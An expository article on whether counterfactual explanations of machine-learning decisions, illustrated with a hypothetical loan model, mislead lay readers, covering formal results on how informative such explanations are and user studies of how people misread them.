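# Whether Counterfactual Explanations Mislead Non-Expert Users About How a Model Decides

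## Counterfactual explanations and what they leave out

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led a machine-learning model to a different output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant, "With an income of 50,000 you would have been approved." The intended readers are often lay users, people without training in machine learning. Anyone with access to the model can verify the explanation by running the model on the changed input, but this confirms the output only for that input. Readers who want to know how the model decides have to infer the rest, and may form a false belief even though the explanation is true.

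### A loan that depends on two numbers

Most models in this field are classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes a list of values describing a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Each item on the list, such as income, age or debt, is an input feature. Developers usually fit the function to past cases whose class they know.

With two features, every possible applicant is a point on a sheet of paper, with income along one edge and debt along the other. The classifier divides the sheet into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, and the line where they meet is the decision boundary. With thirty features, the sheet becomes a thirty-dimensional space, and the boundary may be a folded surface that nobody can picture.

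A hypothetical lender's model approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt is at least 30, with all amounts in thousands. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10.

| Income | Debt | Income − 2 × debt | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | refuse |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | approve |
| 40 | 5 | 30 | approve |
| 44 | 7 | 30 | approve |
| 50 | 11 | 28 | refuse |

The lender could truthfully write "if your income had been 50, we would have approved you" or "if your debt had been 5, we would have approved you". Both are valid counterfactuals because each describes a change that would alter the model's output. But each mentions only one of the two factors, so the applicant couldn't work out from either sentence alone that a thousand of debt counts for as much as two thousand of income.

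### The definition as an optimisation

The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In words, a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values; had those variables taken other values, and had all other variables stayed constant, it would have returned a different score. An ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible. The mathematical version is a search for the changed input x′ that solves

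min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the fitted model, which stays fixed during the search, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from y′. The function d measures the distance between the original input and the changed one, so the second term penalizes large departures from the person's actual situation. The weight λ controls how much the first penalty matters relative to the second, and in practice the algorithm raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

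For the lender, x is (40, 10), f is the score and y′ is 30. Suppose d adds up the changes, measured in thousands. When λ is 1, the search settles on a debt of 5.125 and a score of 29.75, just short of approval. As λ grows, the debt approaches 5. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of the early methods, gives an equivalent form without λ: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′. The solution is the nearest counterfactual, the valid one that differs least from the original.

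Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies across the data, and adding up the results. A change of 10 in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. In the loan example, this distance selects "income 50" if incomes vary more than twice as much as debts, and "debt 5" if they vary less than that. Ordinary straight-line distance in thousands instead selects an income of 42 with a debt of 6. The explanation can therefore change even when the lender's rule and the applicant's finances stay the same.

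### Why the format spread

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. They argued that such explanations need not convey how the algorithm works. Even the small neural network in one of their demonstrations had 941 weights, which made its internal state hard to explain to anyone. A sentence with one or two changed numbers avoids that difficulty, and their distance measure favours short sentences because it tends to leave most features unchanged.

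There was also a psychological argument for counterfactual explanations. According to the psychological literature cited in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people's explanations are typically contrastive, meaning that they address why one thing happened instead of another. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved, and a counterfactual explanation makes that contrast while also giving the applicant something to do.

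Businesses had their own reasons to favor counterfactual explanations. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the format lets a firm use a model of any complexity, keep it secret, make it harder to game, and automatically produce explanations that appear to satisfy legal duties to give reasons. Generating a counterfactual requires only the ability to run the model on new inputs.

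Counterfactual explanations can be short and keep the model secret only because they leave out much of how it works. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this, describing counterfactuals as intentionally restricted to a minimal amount of information. Readers are misled when they mistake advice about one way to get a loan approved for a description of how the lender decides.

### Four false beliefs from a true statement

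Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, distinguish what an explanation conveys from what it leaves unspecified. They call an explanation misleading when readers can easily misconstrue the unspecified part, even if the explanation is accurate and nobody meant to deceive. Four such misconceptions stand out for counterfactual explanations.

One mistaken inference is that the feature named in a counterfactual matters most. Feature importance is how much an input variable contributes to the model's decisions, and a counterfactual does not convey it. An applicant who reads "income 50" may well conclude that the lender cares chiefly about income, even if each thousand of debt moves the score twice as far as each thousand of income. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders whose training data differ, so that one treats an extra $5,000 of income as equivalent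 to a year in the job and the other treats $10,000 that way. This difference alone may lead their explanations to highlight different features. They consider it a more serious possibility that a method that searches for the easiest change could omit a characteristic such as race that largely determined the decision, and leave people thinking that they controlled the outcome.

In the 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. They then generated counterfactuals showing what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. All five counterfactuals changed the test score, but those for the two Black students also changed their race to white. Any of the three white students who saw only their own explanation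 would have had no hint that race affected the prediction. Wachter and colleagues warn that an attribute's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

Our applicant may also wrongly conclude that a higher income is the only way to get a loan. A debt of 5 would also be enough, as would an income of 44 with a debt of 7, or any other point on or beyond the boundary. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals for this reason. Barocas and colleagues argue that each additional counterfactual reveals more of a firm's model, so firms that adopted the format to protect the model will be reluctant to offer many.

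People also generalise from counterfactual explanations to larger changes and to other people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that $10,000 more in her account would have secured approval. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that more than $10,000 would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She might also assume that the same change would work for applicants like her. Under our lender's model, an income of 60 would also succeed. But a neighbour with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 would still fail after the same raise of 10, with a score of 26, and the original applicant would fail at an income of 50 if her debt had meanwhile risen to 11.

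With other models, even the larger raise could fail. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people with two to four years in their current job and rejects those with five or more, so an applicant could wait too long. Günther and colleagues concede that a bank may be unlikely to use a very erratic model, but argue that the applicant cannot tell from the counterfactual whether it does. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) states mathematically that a counterfactual on its own gives the model's output at one point and supports no conclusion about its output at any other.

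The remaining false belief is that the feature causes the outcome in the world outside the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, use the example of a system that predicts whether someone earns at least £30,000. One explanation is that the system would have predicted the higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. This can be true of the system, perhaps because well-paid people more often have offices to put plants in, but it does not follow that Tom should buy a plant. A classifier uses features that correlate with the outcome in its data. Some of these may be effects of the outcome, like an expensive haircut, and the fitting procedure may drop some of the real causes. Counterfactual explanations have the same limitations, since the 2017 definition requires no knowledge of how the world works. Because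 changing the feature does change the model's output, it is easy to conclude that it would also change the salary.

The mistakes described so far are ones that people could make. The careful saver is a hypothetical example, and what an explanation omits cannot show how readers will interpret it. Kuhl and colleagues noted in 2022 that, according to a recent review, only about one in three studies of counterfactual explanations had included any evaluation with users. The first of two questions for the remaining evidence is whether lay readers actually form these beliefs, and how often.

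### Realistic counterfactuals

Much of the technical work on counterfactuals addresses a different complaint, that the nearest one may describe a case that could not exist. *NICE* (2021) gives the example of advising a loan applicant to wait until the age of 140. The law-school demonstration also produced impossible cases, returning grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4 under plain squared distance with race restricted to its two real values.

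These inputs are off the data manifold, the region of possible inputs in which real cases lie. Real applicants occupy only a small part of the space of possible combinations of age, income and debt, because some values never occur, such as an age of 140, and because features tend to vary together. A realistic counterfactual, also called "plausible" or "on-manifold", is one that lies on or near the data manifold.

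The basic formula doesn't keep the search inside this region. Suppose nobody in our lender's records with an income near 40 owes less than 8. The model will still approve an income of 40 with a debt of 5, so "debt 5" remains valid, but it describes an applicant the lender has never seen. A method that stays with the data might instead return an income of 46 and a debt of 8. Verma and colleagues draw the trade-off as two paths across the decision boundary, a short one that leaves the manifold and a longer one that follows it, and *P²CE* (2026) uses a similar picture. Wachter and colleagues had already written that a counterfactual's coming from a possible world matters at least as much as its being close.

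There is no agreed test of realism, however. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that some methods measure the distance to the nearest real case, others measure the density of cases along the way, and others use a compressed representation of the training data. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) ask that someone who follows the advice end up with a credit profile like those of people who have repaid their loans, which is stricter than asking for a profile that looks like an ordinary applicant's.

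A counterfactual can be valid and realistic and still represent the model poorly. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used three methods to alter an image of a nine so that the network would classify it as a seven. All three worked, each with high confidence from the network. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looked like noise, and only the third looked much like a seven. But the third method relied on a second model trained to represent real digits, so it is unclear how much of the image's resemblance to a seven came from the network being explained.

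They call the missing property faithfulness. A realistic counterfactual looks like a draw from p(x | y′), the true distribution of cases in the desired class, while a faithful one looks like a draw from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution learned by the model with parameters θ. The two distributions are nearly the same if the model has learned the data well and differ if it has not. Suppose the lender's software records an unknown debt as 999, and a differently trained model approves everyone with that entry. "If your debt had been 999, we would have approved you" would be valid and very informative about the model, but useless as advice. A method that returns only realistic cases would never produce it.

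The definitions do not settle the second question, whether realistic counterfactuals make lay readers less likely to form false beliefs. Advice that describes a real kind of applicant may be easier to learn from. But "income 46 and debt 8" is still a single point, and it shows no more about the weight of debt than "debt 5" did. A sensible-looking example could even do harm by persuading people that the model is sensible too.

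## Mathematical analysis of how much one counterfactual reveals

A valid counterfactual gives a model's output at one changed input, and many different models can share that output. The loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, in thousands, knows that an income of 50 would have led to approval. This is true of the lender's actual rule, model A below, but it is also true of the other two models.

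- Model A approves applicants whose income minus twice their debt is at least 30.
- Model B approves anyone with an income of at least 50 and ignores debt.
- Model C approves incomes from 50 up to but not including 55, and also ignores debt.

| Income | Debt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 50 | 10 | approve | approve | approve |
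| 50 | 15 | refuse | approve | approve |
| 60 | 10 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 40 | 5 | approve | refuse | refuse |

The applicant has seen only the top two rows, where the models agree. Someone who reaches an income of 50 but has also borrowed another 5 gets the loan under B and C but not under A. Someone who exceeds the advice by earning 60 is refused only under C. Paying the debt down to 5 works only under A.

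A single rejection by model A also has many valid counterfactuals, since every input that A approves is one. *Why Here and Not There?* (2022) calls this the "Rashomon effect" and notes that it is unclear which of the valid explanations, or how many, a user should see. Choosing the nearest counterfactual doesn't always leave just one. If incomes vary exactly twice as much as debts, the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend makes every point on A's boundary between "income 50" and "debt 5" equally near.

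### Which models an explanation rules out

Whether "income 50" is informative depends on which models the reader thought possible beforehand. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) built a formal definition on this idea in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which they revised in November 2026 under the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* The paper deals with explanations of single decisions by an existing model.

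The definition starts from a set F of functions, which stands for everything the reader considers possible. Let f be the lender's actual function and x₀ the applicant's input. Learning the prediction shrinks F to

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀).

Learning the explanation shrinks the set of possible functions again, from F_predict to F_explain, which contains the members of F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct. The explanation is "non-trivial" if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. This is a very weak requirement, because almost any statement excludes at least one function out of infinitely many.

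The stricter test looks at how the remaining functions treat other people. Draw a sample S of n cases at random from the population, and list every combination of outputs that functions in each set can produce on those cases. The explanation is informative for that n if

Pr over S [ F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ] > 0.

There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a combination of outputs that was previously possible. Günther and colleagues chose this test because people who ask how a model reached its prediction usually want to know how it behaves on other inputs, particularly similar ones. The 2025 version instead compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. The revised paper keeps that comparison as a sufficient condition.

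Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses A, B, C or a fourth model, D, which requires an income of at least 60. All four refuse the applicant, so all four are in F_predict. The explanation "Income 50" eliminates D. Suppose another person, drawn at random, has an income of 52 and a debt of 5. Models A, B and C approve this person, while D refuses, so the applicant can rule out a refusal only after seeing the explanation. Since people like this make up some positive share of the population, the explanation is informative.

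Now let F contain every possible function. One of them matches D everywhere except at an income of exactly 50 and a debt of exactly 10, where it approves. "Income 50" is true of this patched function, which still refuses the person with an income of 52, so that refusal is possible again. The explanation eliminates D but not the patched function, even though the two differ only at (50, 10) and will almost surely give the same outputs on a random sample.

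### The theorem on weak and strong counterfactuals

The main result on counterfactuals, Theorem 8.1, distinguishes two kinds. A weak counterfactual is any input to which the model gives a different label. A strong counterfactual comes with a guarantee that it is the nearest such input. The theorem assumes scores between −1 and 1 whose sign determines the decision, and a population with positive density, meaning that cases can turn up anywhere in the input space. It has three parts:

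1. Weak counterfactuals are fully uninformative for decision trees of arbitrary depth, for continuous functions and for differentiable functions.
2. Weak counterfactuals are informative for decision trees of depth at most K and for Lipschitz-continuous functions with constant L.
3. Strong counterfactuals are informative for decision trees of arbitrary depth, for continuous functions and for differentiable functions.

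"Fully uninformative" means that the explanation fails the test for every function in the class, for almost every x₀ and for every sample size.

The proof of part 1 generalises the patch. For any g in F_predict and any random sample x₁, …, xₙ, with probability 1 none of the sampled points is x₀ or the counterfactual x_C. Each of the three classes contains a function that passes through any given finite set of points, so each contains one with the right score at x₀, the other label at x_C, and the same outputs as g on the whole sample. That function belongs to F_explain, so the explanation does not rule out g's outputs on the sample.

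The positive-density assumption matters because, if the lender recorded incomes and debts in whole thousands, a sample could include someone at exactly (50, 10), and the explanation would pass the test. For the flexible classes, though, it would pass only because it reveals the decision for people with those exact figures.

A decision tree sorts cases through yes-or-no tests, such as "is income at least 50?", and its depth is the largest number of tests any case goes through. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender's tree has only one test. The refused input and the counterfactual differ only in income, so the test must concern income, with a cutoff above 40 and no higher than 50. Debt is therefore irrelevant, and every income above 50 succeeds. With that background knowledge, a single sentence reveals almost the whole model. If the tree may have two tests, model C becomes possible again,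 and the applicant can no longer be sure about an income of 60.

The proof for depth K uses the fact that a tree of that depth has at most 2^K leaves, the final groups into which it sorts cases. Günther and colleagues construct a sample whose alternating labels require every leaf, so no tree of that depth can match those labels and also give the required label at x_C. The construction needs at least 2^K − 1 cases, which is 1 for a single test and 1,023 for a depth of ten. An explanation of a deep tree can therefore be informative in the formal sense while excluding only very intricate patterns of decisions.

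### What a guarantee of nearness adds

Under model A and straight-line distance, the nearest approved input is an income of 42 and a debt of 6. Reaching it requires a raise of 2 and a debt reduction of 4, so the distance is √(2² + 4²) = √20, or about 4.47. If the lender guarantees that this is the nearest counterfactual, the applicant can conclude that the model refuses every input inside a circle of radius 4.47 around their own. For example, an income of 43 with a debt of 8 is 3.61 away, and model A refuses it with a score of 27. The proof of part 3 uses the fact that some random samples fall entirely inside this circle, where functions in F_predict can approve people but functions in F_explain cannot.

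If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest approved input, the applicant can infer that all closer inputs are refused, but little about inputs farther away. Suppose the lender had guaranteed that "income 50" was nearest. This would rule out model A, which approves inputs much less than 10 away. Models B and C would both remain possible, because (50, 10) is the nearest approved input for each. Even with this guarantee, the applicant would not know whether an income of 60 is enough.

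Background knowledge again makes a large difference. An applicant who knew the boundary was a straight line could determine it completely from the strong counterfactual (42, 6). The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, and only the line income − 2 × debt = 30 passes through (42, 6) at a right angle to the applicant's path. The applicant would then know how the lender weighs debt against income. The weak counterfactual "income 50" would leave infinitely many possible lines, with very different weights for debt.

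Günther and colleagues regard strong counterfactuals as rare in practice because search algorithms rely on heuristics, which usually find a good answer without proving it is the best. For some models, heuristics are no longer necessary. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) turns the search into a series of logical questions of the form "is there a valid counterfactual within distance δ?" The algorithm returns a counterfactual and a lower bound on the distance to the nearest one. Any positive lower bound would be enough for the proof in part 3, because the model refuses everyone within that distance of the applicant.

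Much of the later work concerns tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, found provably nearest counterfactuals within seconds, even for large ensembles. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared several exact methods on ten datasets and three types of ensemble. Their own method searches the finite set of intervals between the trees' cutoffs. The search is exact, even for a feature such as income that can take infinitely many values, because the trees give the same output for every value within an interval. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), nearest counterfactuals are straightforward to compute for linear models but hard to compute for deep neural networks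 and very large tree ensembles.

Without such a guarantee, the error can be large. Khouna and colleagues report that heuristics for tree ensembles regularly overshoot, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. If a method returned "income 100" for our applicant, the counterfactual would be valid for model A, but a reader who took it for the smallest sufficient raise would wrongly conclude that 60 was too little.

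A popular compromise is to look for the smallest change to any single feature. This gives short explanations, and for model A it yields "debt 5". Günther and colleagues show that such explanations remain uninformative for the flexible classes, even if the search is exact, because the guarantee covers only changes to one feature at a time. The applicant learns that debts between 5 and 15 fail at an income of exactly 40, and that incomes between 35 and 45 fail at a debt of exactly 10. Those inputs form two lines on the sheet, and a random applicant has zero probability of landing on either. Günther and colleagues report that every relaxed definition of a nearest counterfactual they tried failed in this way.

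### A limit on how fast the score can change

The applicant probably cares more about the inputs near the target than about those near the starting point. A Lipschitz condition can guarantee approval for inputs near the target. A model's score is Lipschitz-continuous with constant L if it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. If the score at the counterfactual exceeds the threshold by a margin m, the model must also approve every input less than m / L away, because the score can't fall by as much as m over that distance.

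Suppose model A's score is income − 2 × debt and its threshold is 30. The score changes fastest, by √5 (about 2.24) per thousand, when income and debt move in opposite directions and debt moves twice as far. If the lender offers "income 55, debt 10", that target scores 35, which is 5 above the threshold, so the safe radius is 5 / √5, also about 2.24. An applicant who ended up with an income of 54 and a debt of 11 would be 1.41 away from the target and could count on approval without knowing anything else about the model. Their actual score would be 32. An income of 60 is outside the radius, so behaviour like model C's is still possible further out.

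"Income 50, debt 10" scores exactly 30, so its margin and safe radius are both zero. The same is true of the nearest counterfactual, (42, 6), and every other point on the boundary. Searching for the smallest change therefore removes the margin that would make the advice robust. Some methods do leave a margin. *RECAST* (2026) presents a method for copying a model from its counterfactuals, and in its experiments the counterfactuals' scores were concentrated well above the decision threshold of 0.5. But a margin helps an applicant only if the lender reports the score and a trustworthy value of L.

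If the lender discloses L and the label "approve" but not the counterfactual's score, the applicant learns much less. An input at distance r from the counterfactual cannot score more than L × r below the threshold. The explanation is still informative because it rules out scores far below the threshold for nearby inputs, but inputs right next to the counterfactual could still be narrowly refused.

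### Several counterfactuals at once

If the applicant is choosing among A, B and C, a second counterfactual of the kind Wachter and colleagues recommended, such as "debt 5 would also have been enough", rules out B and C. But if any function is possible, infinitely many still fit both counterfactuals, including one that approves anyone with an income of at least 50 or a debt of at most 5.

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results still hold when the reader has explanations for any finite number of cases. The proof for weak counterfactuals hardly changes, because a function flexible enough to fit any finite set of points can fit a thousand counterfactuals as easily as one. Refused applicants who pooled their letters would learn the model's output at each listed input, but nothing about its output at other inputs chosen at random.

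This seems to conflict with research on model theft, in which an attacker collects counterfactuals to build a copy of the model. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives how the copy's error falls as the number of counterfactuals grows. The difference comes from the assumptions, because the paper's exact result requires nearest counterfactuals and a convex decision boundary, one without dents. If the approved region is convex and (42, 6) is the nearest approved input, then no input is approved on the applicant's side of the line that crosses the applicant's path at a right angle at (42, 6). Nearest counterfactuals for many applicants give many such lines, which together form a polygon that closes in on the true boundary.

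The paper also gives probabilistic guarantees for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network built from flat pieces, and approximate guarantees for a broader class that includes functions with local Lipschitz limits. These results all restrict F, so they fit the pattern of Theorem 8.1. *RECAST* notes that an attacker with only a limited number of counterfactuals, all for people on one side of the boundary, cannot single out one decision surface. Lay users are in a much weaker position, since each typically has one counterfactual and does not know the model's type.

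### Whether realistic counterfactuals reveal more

Theorem 8.1 assumes that cases can occur anywhere, so it does not directly cover data confined to a manifold. The paper's only result about manifolds concerns SHAP, a method that assigns each feature a share of the prediction. SHAP values depend partly on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Günther and colleagues give an example in which SHAP explanations are informative when the data fill a square but fully uninformative when the data lie only on its diagonal.

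The argument about weak counterfactuals also applies to realistic ones. It requires a class of functions that can fit any finite set of points and a random sample that misses the counterfactual, and neither condition depends on whether the counterfactual resembles a real applicant. In the loan example, the realistic counterfactual was "income 46, debt 8". A function that matches model D except for approving that exact input is compatible with this counterfactual, yet it refuses everyone else with an income below 60. Realism therefore adds no information about other cases for a reader who can't rule out any functions in advance.

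Making a counterfactual realistic can help if the reader knows a Lipschitz limit. The counterfactual "income 40, debt 2" scores 36 under model A, so its safe radius is about 2.68. But nobody in the lender's records with an income near 40 owes less than 8, so the guarantee covers no actual applicant. A counterfactual that lies among real cases and clears the decision threshold by a margin gives a guarantee that some people can use.

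Exact solvers such as those of Parmentier and Vidal can restrict the search to plausible inputs by adding an isolation forest, a model that detects outliers, as a constraint, but their guarantee of nearness then applies only to those inputs. If nobody owes less than 8, the nearest plausible counterfactual is "income 46, debt 8", at a distance of about 6.32, and model A refuses every plausible applicant closer than that. But it approves an income of 40 with a debt of 5, which is only 5 away. An applicant who didn't know about the restriction would wrongly conclude that paying off half the debt could not work.

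### Whether the models in use are that strange

The negative results depend on functions that no lender would knowingly deploy, such as one that refuses everyone below an income of 60 except at a single point, so one could object that they have little bearing on real credit models. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues point out that applicants cannot tell which kind of model they face. They also compare two models trained on the same Californian census data to predict income. In the region they plotted, a decision tree of depth ten had a regular boundary, while a random forest of 20 decision trees had a ragged one. One counterfactual for the random forest recommended longer working hours, but it stopped being valid if the hours rose beyond the recommended number.

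So behaviour like that of model C does occur in an ordinary type of model fitted to real data. But the plot shows only one forest, which the researchers chose as an illustration, so it does not show how often counterfactuals fail in this way.

A stronger version of the objection is that the formal test checks only whether an explanation makes some combination of outputs impossible, not whether it makes one unlikely. Suppose the applicant is 99% sure that the lender uses A, B, C or D, considers these four equally likely, and reserves the last 1% for any other function. Over that full set of functions, "income 50" is uninformative by the formal test. Yet it eliminates D, and so raises the applicant's confidence that an income of 52 would succeed from about 75% to about 99%. This inference is reasonable, and the theorem does not contradict it. The theorem shows that the confidence comes from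 the applicant's prior beliefs about lenders, which the explanation cannot confirm.

An explanation can be useful to the person who receives it and still fail the test. Suppose the lender adds that the application would also succeed with any income above 50 if the debt stayed at 10. This excludes model C and answers a question the applicant is likely to have. But Günther and colleagues prove that such a promise, made for a single counterfactual, is not enough for informativeness, because a random person has zero probability of owing exactly 10.

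As a remedy, they propose that the provider state a region in which the advice holds. A counterfactual is "stable" if the model approves everyone inside some box around it, and they prove that a stable counterfactual is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. For model A, the lender could write, "With an income of 55 you would have been approved, and so would anyone with an income above 54 and a debt below 12." The worst corner of that box scores 54 − 24 = 30, so the claim is true. This statement amounts to an interval counterfactual and, unlike the Lipschitz guarantee, requires no arithmetic from the reader.

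An explanation card puts such a region into words. In the paper's example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant without savings is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. An applicant who saw only the counterfactual would have little reason to suspect that a checking account might matter. For a single decision tree, the provider can read the region off the leaf that contains the counterfactual. This region may be smaller than necessary, since applicants in a neighbouring leaf may also be approved. It may also be so small that the advice is worthless in practice, but the card would at least show that.

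People given a counterfactual may not draw the conclusions that the mathematics supports. Günther and colleagues stress that their definition does not specify what the information in an explanation consists of or how a person could extract it. Few applicants given a strong counterfactual would draw a circle around their own finances to work out what it implies. An unsupported inference can also be correct. An applicant who expects an income of 60 to succeed is right under models A and B and wrong only under C. The paper on explanation cards leaves it to future user studies to find out how people actually interpret explanations and whether the cards would prevent misinterpretations.

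## Experiments on the false beliefs lay readers form

Researchers have directly tested two of the four false beliefs with lay users: that the feature named in a counterfactual matters most to the model, and that it causes the outcome in the real world. There is much less evidence on whether readers think that only one change would work, or that larger changes would work too.

### Recognising what an explanation leaves out

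Xuan, Small and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online panel. Of these, 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms, and about 70% had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation of a medical prediction.

The researchers trained their models on a real diabetes dataset. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99. Both are simple enough to inspect, so the researchers could verify the explanations against the model. Misunderstandings therefore cannot be blamed, as they often are, on an explanation that poorly approximates a complicated model.

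For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement concerned "explicated" information, which the explanation settles, and some participants saw a true version while others saw a false one. The other statement concerned "unspecified" information, which is relevant but not settled by the explanation, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer". To stop participants from combining what they had learned, the researchers randomised the order and told them that each explanation concerned a different patient and disease.

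One counterfactual for a high-risk patient, for example, was that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29 would have led to a low-risk prediction. The unspecified statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in this patient's result.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct on explicated information | Unsupported conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
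| Decision surface | A map of the predictions for different values of two features | 85% | These two features are the most influential |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature | 68% | Raising certain features would raise the predicted risk |
| Counterfactual | A sentence with two changed values | 53% | These two features are the most influential |
| Model architecture | The tree itself, or the equation and its weights | 50% | A particular feature has the most impact |

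Only 39% of participants recognised that they could not infer feature importance from the counterfactual, but participants did significantly worse on the unspecified statements for all three other explanations. The comparison with the decision surface is especially useful because, in the decision-tree materials, both explanations were tested with an identically worded unsupported statement. Participants were more likely to accept or reject it without grounds after seeing the decision surface, which maps two features, than after reading the counterfactual, which describes two features in a sentence.

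Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most over-interpret the explanations they understand best. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the bar chart or the map, and as the least detailed of the four explanations. The 39% could therefore reflect confusion, since someone who didn't understand a counterfactual might choose "cannot infer" and be scored as recognising its limits.

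### What the scores mean when people can guess

With three answer options, a participant choosing at random would be right a third of the time. The score of 53% is clearly above that level, but the score of 39% could be due to chance, since sampling error with 200 people is about seven percentage points in either direction. By this standard, the group as a whole showed little sign of knowing that a counterfactual does not reveal feature importance.

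However, participants did not choose at random. They selected "cannot infer" an average of 1.875 times in eight questions, whereas random choice would give 2.67. They chose it nearly twice as often for the question about a counterfactual and feature importance as for the other questions, where they chose it about 21% of the time even though it was the correct answer to half or nearly half of them. This suggests that some people did notice that a counterfactual doesn't show feature importance. Xuan and colleagues also checked whether unsure participants were using the option as a default, and found that those with low confidence chose it only slightly more often, 1.95 times on average.

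The score of 53% is also complicated by a note that appeared below the counterfactual. In the decision-tree group, one version of the explicated statement was that a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would have left the result unchanged. The other was that lowering the BMI to 29 without changing the glucose would have been enough to change it. Neither statement can be judged from a valid counterfactual alone, so participants could judge them only by relying on the note, which described the counterfactual as the smallest possible change to the two features that would reverse the prediction. In Günther and colleagues' terms, the note brought a weak counterfactual closer to a strong one.

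The researchers marked "cannot infer" as wrong, but a reader who overlooked the note and gave that answer was reasoning correctly about a weak counterfactual. A reader who distrusted the note also had good reason, because the researchers used a method for realistic counterfactuals, which may not return the smallest change. So some of the 47% who failed this question may have been reasoning carefully.

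We can't conclude from the 39% that the other 61% formed a false belief. Some of them may have answered "false", which is also unsupported but is the opposite of the predicted mistake. Those who answered "true" may have been right about the model, since the test was whether the explanation justified the conclusion, not whether the conclusion was correct. The experiment also had no group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell how many people would have called glucose and BMI the most influential factors anyway.

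A reader who infers that the feature named in a counterfactual is the most important one can be right. With a linear rule such as model A and the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the search changes the feature with the largest product of weight and typical variation. If it returns "income 50", a typical difference in income moves the score more than a typical difference in debt. An applicant who concludes that income matters most is right in this sense, but wrong about the effect of each thousand. But the applicant has no way of knowing that the rule is linear or which distance the lender used.

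### How people reason from a counterfactual

In *Explanation Navigator*, three of the same researchers later interviewed nine people about their reasoning (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). All nine had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. They saw explanations of why "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit, had received a score of 31 from a small neural network. For each explanation, the researchers asked which three features had the biggest impact, whether the current value of a certain feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to score 50.

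A counterfactual answers only the last of these questions. All nine interviewees understood that Alex would have to make the suggested changes together. But seven also thought the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important ones for the original score. Four used the direction of a change to infer how the current value had affected the score. If Alex needed to increase a feature, they assumed its current value had counted against him. One assumed that changing the value further would keep moving the score in the same direction, which is false for a lender who approves incomes from 50 to 55 but not above.

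These numbers are weak evidence of how common the mistakes are, because nine people is a small sample and asking which three features had the biggest impact implies that the explanation contains the answer. The online experiment at least offered "cannot infer" as an option. The reasons people gave in the interviews are more valuable. Interviewees usually made up a plausible rule for how the explanation worked, such as "the smallest change uses the most important features", and applied it to get an answer, rather than concluding that information was missing.

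### Confidence and the sense of understanding

Readers' confidence in their unsupported conclusions matters because a mistaken reader who feels unsure may ask questions or seek advice. In the experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Across all four explanation types, average confidence was 72 for explicated information and 67 for unspecified information, a small drop given how much worse participants did on unspecified information.

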